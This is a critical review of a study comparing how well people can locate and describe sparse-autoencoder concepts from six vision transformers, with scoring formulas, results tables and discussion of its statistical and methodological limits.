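Most user studies of concepts compare several explanation methods on the same network. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers should also compare the networks themselves. Forced-choice scores suit this comparison poorly, because answering by exclusion inflates them more for some networks than for others. In the paper's main experiment, participants instead clicked where a concept occurs in a new image, or described the concept in their own words.

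The study covered six vision transformers. Two, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised models, which learn from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. They are CLIP and SigLIP, two similar image-and-text models, and DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. All four are about the size of ViT-B. Colin and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are harder for people to understand than ViT-B, and that their greater capability doesn't explain the difference.

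### The same 559 images for every network

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes an activation vector for each. Colin and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, using patches from about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder could use 38 concepts at a time from a set of 7,680 (3,840 for ViT-S).

The researchers chose concepts using a shared set of images, one from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories, because random selection might have compared one network's important concepts with another's unimportant ones. They trained a linear classifier on top of each network and, for each image, selected the three concepts that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. A concept's contribution was its score multiplied by the rate at which the class logit rises with that score. They excluded concepts active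 in more than 10% of all patches.

This gave 1,677 image-concept pairs per network. The same concept could be important for several images, so there were fewer distinct concepts, from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

A pilot test with 80 DINOv2 neurons had suggested testing many concepts briefly instead of a few thoroughly. Random selections of 60 neurons reproduced the average for all 80 almost exactly, partly because each selection contained three quarters of the full set. But even 30 neurons gave a steadier estimate than all 80 with only three answers each.

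### Clicking on the concept

In both tasks, participants saw nine prototype images, a heatmap for each, and a feature visualisation. In the pointing task, they also saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the concept to be. They were warned that the concept might not be the main object.

The answer key was a heatmap of the new photograph, made with a method called RISE. RISE covers random parts of an image many times and records how the concept's activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click, and let p_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

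s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. Suppose the concept occupies a small area, so that 80% of the pixels lie at or below the mean (p_μ = 0.8). A click with p = 0.9 then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75, and a click with p = 0.6 scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. With a more diffuse heatmap, where p_μ = 0.5, the click with p = 0.9 would score 0.9. A click therefore needs a higher p to earn the same score when the concept is confined to a small area.

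Random clicking would not average 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. The first version of their paper claimed that it would, but the current version omits that sentence. Random clicks average 0.25 below the mean and 0.75 above it, so the overall average is 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ, where p_μ is the share of clicks below the mean. With p_μ = 0.8, the average is only 0.35. The error puts networks with small, local concepts at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why such networks did well.

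A more serious problem is that people don't click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object could do quite well, because the concepts were chosen for their importance to the predicted class. The 2021 occlusion experiment had used a group without reference images to measure how well people could guess, but this study had no group that clicked without an explanation. The lack of such a group also matters for the comparison between networks, since a network trained to name the object in a photograph may have more of its concepts on that object than a network trained for general use.

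### Describing the concept

In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the concept and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers sampled about 300 concepts per network, spread evenly from those people had located well to those they had located badly.

The first measure, which Colin and colleagues call plausibility, is how well the description fits the images. They cut a small square around the heatmap's peak in each of the nine prototype images. CLIP converts the squares and the description into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description's vector and each square's. The scores lie between 0.13 and 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different concept average 0.19.

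The squares are meant to give higher scores to descriptions that go beyond the name of the object. For one concept, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 when CLIP compared them with whole images. With the squares, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290.

The other measure, agreement between people, is a form of description similarity. It replaces the ICE study's word vectors with MPNet, a language model that gives each sentence a single vector. Like the ICE study's measure but unlike the fit score, it has no baseline from descriptions of different concepts.

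### Results

For *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre recruited about 440 people through Prolific. They kept the 377 who passed at least four of six practice questions, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished in a normal time. They report 228 participants for the pointing task, or about 40 per network, which leaves 149 for the describing task. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses, of which 4,470 are descriptions.

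The table gives medians for pointing, fit and agreement, and averages for confidence. The HSIC column shows how the same clicks scored against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC.

| | Pointing (RISE) | Pointing (HSIC) | Fit | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
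| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models on pointing, fit and agreement (p < 0.001 for each difference). But it is the only supervised model of their size, so the comparison between the two ways of training depends on a single network. The smaller ViT-S scored only slightly higher than CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing.

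The pointing result also depends on which method supplies the answer key. Colin and colleagues write that HSIC preserves the broad order. ViT-B remains first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls from second place to fourth. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71 (p = 0.11). HSIC is only a partly independent check, because both methods alter parts of the image and may share errors that come from unnatural images.

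The significance tests for pointing appear to treat every click as independent, although each person made about 39. An earlier workshop paper, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), analysed the same task with a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between images. It found no significant difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3, whose medians were 71.2 and 78.1. That gap is slightly larger than ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3 in the later study, so those two differences might not be significant under the stricter analysis.

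The describing task gives the conclusion firmer support. Agreement between people doesn't depend on an answer key, and ViT-B clearly leads on that measure. The fit score relies on CLIP, which is also one of the six networks under test, but the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. ViT-B always ranked first among the five networks of its size and SigLIP always ranked last, even when the scoring used another copy of SigLIP. CLIP's own rank was less stable, at third when the scoring used CLIP but fifth when it used a model called BLIP.

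All the images came from ImageNet, and the study used concepts that matter for classifying them. Supervised vision transformers are usually trained on ImageNet labels. If the two supervised models here were, the study tested them on the task they were trained for, but tested the foundation models on only one of their many uses. The models might rank differently on concepts that matter for other uses, such as estimating depth.

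### Confidence without understanding

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose concepts they located worst and agreed on least. Across the six networks, confidence was only weakly related to fit (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Similarly, in the ICE study, people matched PCA's concepts on ImageNet badly but with high confidence.

DINOv2's result matters in practice because researchers have treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. Colin and colleagues warn that a network can feel more interpretable than it is. One possible reason is that prototype images can look coherent as whole pictures, so viewers can easily name the object they share even if the concept is something else.

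The averages differ by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, though, and ViT-B came second in confidence. If each person described the concepts of only one network, each group had about 25 people, and a few self-assured participants could change the order. The study shows that confidence can't replace a test of understanding, but not that DINOv2 is especially misleading.

### Local concepts and broad categories

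Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that go with higher scores. The strongest was locality, the degree to which a concept's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, they compute

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖x‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if a single pixel has all the activation and 0 if all pixels are equal. For four pixels with the values (1, 1, 0, 0), it is (2 − 2/1.41) / (2 − 1), or about 0.59.

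Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a small active region gives people something definite to look at, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what its parts have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was easier to understand than DINOv2 on all three measures.

Two of these correlations may share a weakness, because locality, the pointing score and the squares behind the fit score all come from RISE heatmaps. If RISE is less accurate for diffuse concepts, people would score lower on those concepts even if they understood them equally well. A small square around the peak will also miss more of a diffuse concept. The correlation with agreement avoids both problems, but it is the weakest of the three and only just significant (p = 0.048).

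H also ignores whether the active pixels are next to each other, so (1, 0, 0, 1) gives 0.59 as well. The researchers roughly measured grouping by how well a heatmap compresses as an image file. This measure was significantly related to agreement, but not to pointing or fit.

The second property was agreement with people's judgements of similarity. In a typical test, people see three images and pick the one least like the others, and the network's choice is computed from its activations. Coarse comparisons use images from different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and grass, while fine comparisons use similar images, such as two species of butterfly. Coarse agreement, measured on a dataset called THINGS, correlated with all three scores at about 0.85. Fine agreement did not correlate significantly with any of them, and neither did the overlap between the image regions that people and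 networks rely on.

### What six networks can show

None of the scores correlated significantly with performance on three tasks: classifying images, labelling the regions of a scene, and grouping the parts of an object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal to task performance". With six networks, however, an ordinary correlation must be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between pointing and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, which is consistent with both a strong trade-off and no relation. All six correlations with classification and scene labelling were negative, the strongest at −0.77.

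The table shows why the choice of statistic matters. The first three columns come from the extended abstract by Colin and colleagues, and the last column gives the share of activation variance that the autoencoder reproduces.

| | ImageNet accuracy | Fine agreement | Coarse agreement | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 78.9% | 83.9% | 50.6% | 71.5% |
| ViT-S | 78.2% | 85.2% | 47.5% | 71.5% |
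| CLIP | 78.2% | 83.5% | 50.7% | 72.6% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 43.3% | 82.1% |
| SigLIP | 80.0% | 85.1% | 40.8% | 89.6% |
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 41.9% | 80.2% |

The main paper reports correlations with pointing of −0.48 for accuracy and 0.84 for coarse agreement. It calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the networks, but recalculating from the published values shows that they are Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves. The Spearman correlations are about −0.75 for accuracy and 0.77 for coarse agreement, and neither is statistically significant. By this measure, accuracy is almost as closely related to pointing as coarse agreement is, although supposedly only coarse agreement matters.

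Colin and colleagues also tested each of 11 properties against three scores. Seven of the 33 tests were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance, but only the correlation between locality and fit would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. They acknowledge that six networks give little statistical power and that locality and coarse agreement may vary together.

Comparing two versions of the same network can avoid some of these limits. In their workshop paper, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on people's fine-grained similarity judgements. The pointing score rose from 71.2 to 86.8, about ViT-B's level, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%.

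Both changes complicate the conclusions from the six networks. Fine agreement seemed irrelevant among those networks, but it varied only between 83.5% and 87.8%, so an effect would have been hard to see. The further training raised it from 86.8% to 95.5%. The loss of accuracy suggests that capability and interpretability can conflict, at least when interpretability is improved this way. The concepts also became visibly more local, which supports the other main finding. But the training changed several properties of one network at once, so it can't show which of them helped people.

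### The autoencoder between the network and the participant

Participants judged concepts that an autoencoder had found, so a low score may be due to a poor autoencoder rather than a network that is hard to understand. Colin and colleagues point out that the autoencoders reproduced the foundation models' activations better than the supervised models'. They also trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start. The share of concepts with a reasonably close match in the second autoencoder ranged from 50% for CLIP to 84% for DINOv2. Counting only these stable concepts changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

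These checks make an obvious failure of the autoencoders unlikely, but accurate reconstruction isn't evidence of clear concepts. Across the six networks, the share of variance reproduced correlates at about −0.94 with the fit score, which is stronger than the correlation for coarse agreement. The correlation may be a coincidence among six networks, or the same settings may produce different kinds of concepts in different networks.

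In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the settings matter. They trained three types of autoencoder on a ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP. A captioning model described the patches of each image, and a language model used the captions and activations to infer what a concept stood for. The language model then predicted the concept's activations in other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

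On 100 ImageNet classes, SigLIP ranked first with the standard type of autoencoder (0.35, against 0.28 for DINOv2 and 0.21 for the ViT). It ranked last with a matching pursuit autoencoder (0.32, against 0.43 for DINOv2 and 0.42 for the ViT). With the type that Colin and colleagues used, all three networks scored below 0.09, and the ViT ranked last. But the ViT ranked first on the monosemanticity score with every type of autoencoder.

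This shows that a ranking of networks can change with the autoencoder, and Colin and colleagues used only one type of autoencoder, with one setting. It doesn't overturn the human results, because captions lose much of what an image shows, and Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with people's answers for only two concepts.

A baseline of meaningless concepts would help separate the two influences. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the directions or activation patterns of autoencoders to random values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. If people could locate and describe meaningless concepts nearly as well as the trained ones in this study, the difference between 86 and 71 would be weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

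### Agreement on the wrong description

People may all describe a concept in the same way and still be wrong about what the network responds to. Suppose a concept responds to any bright spot on a dark background, but its nine prototype images all show traffic lights. Participants would agree on "traffic light", the words would match the images according to CLIP, and a click on the lamp would earn a high score. The concept would count as understood on all three measures, but people would wrongly expect it not to respond to a torch at night.

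Colin and colleagues concede that CLIP does not directly measure whether a description captures the concept. They consider a direct test impossible at present because there is no reliable way to compare a sentence with one of the networks' internal features. Edited images, which *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses to test annotated attributes, might make a direct test possible. Researchers could remove the traffic light from a street scene, or add a torch to a dark scene, and check whether the concept's activation changes as they would expect from a participant's own description.
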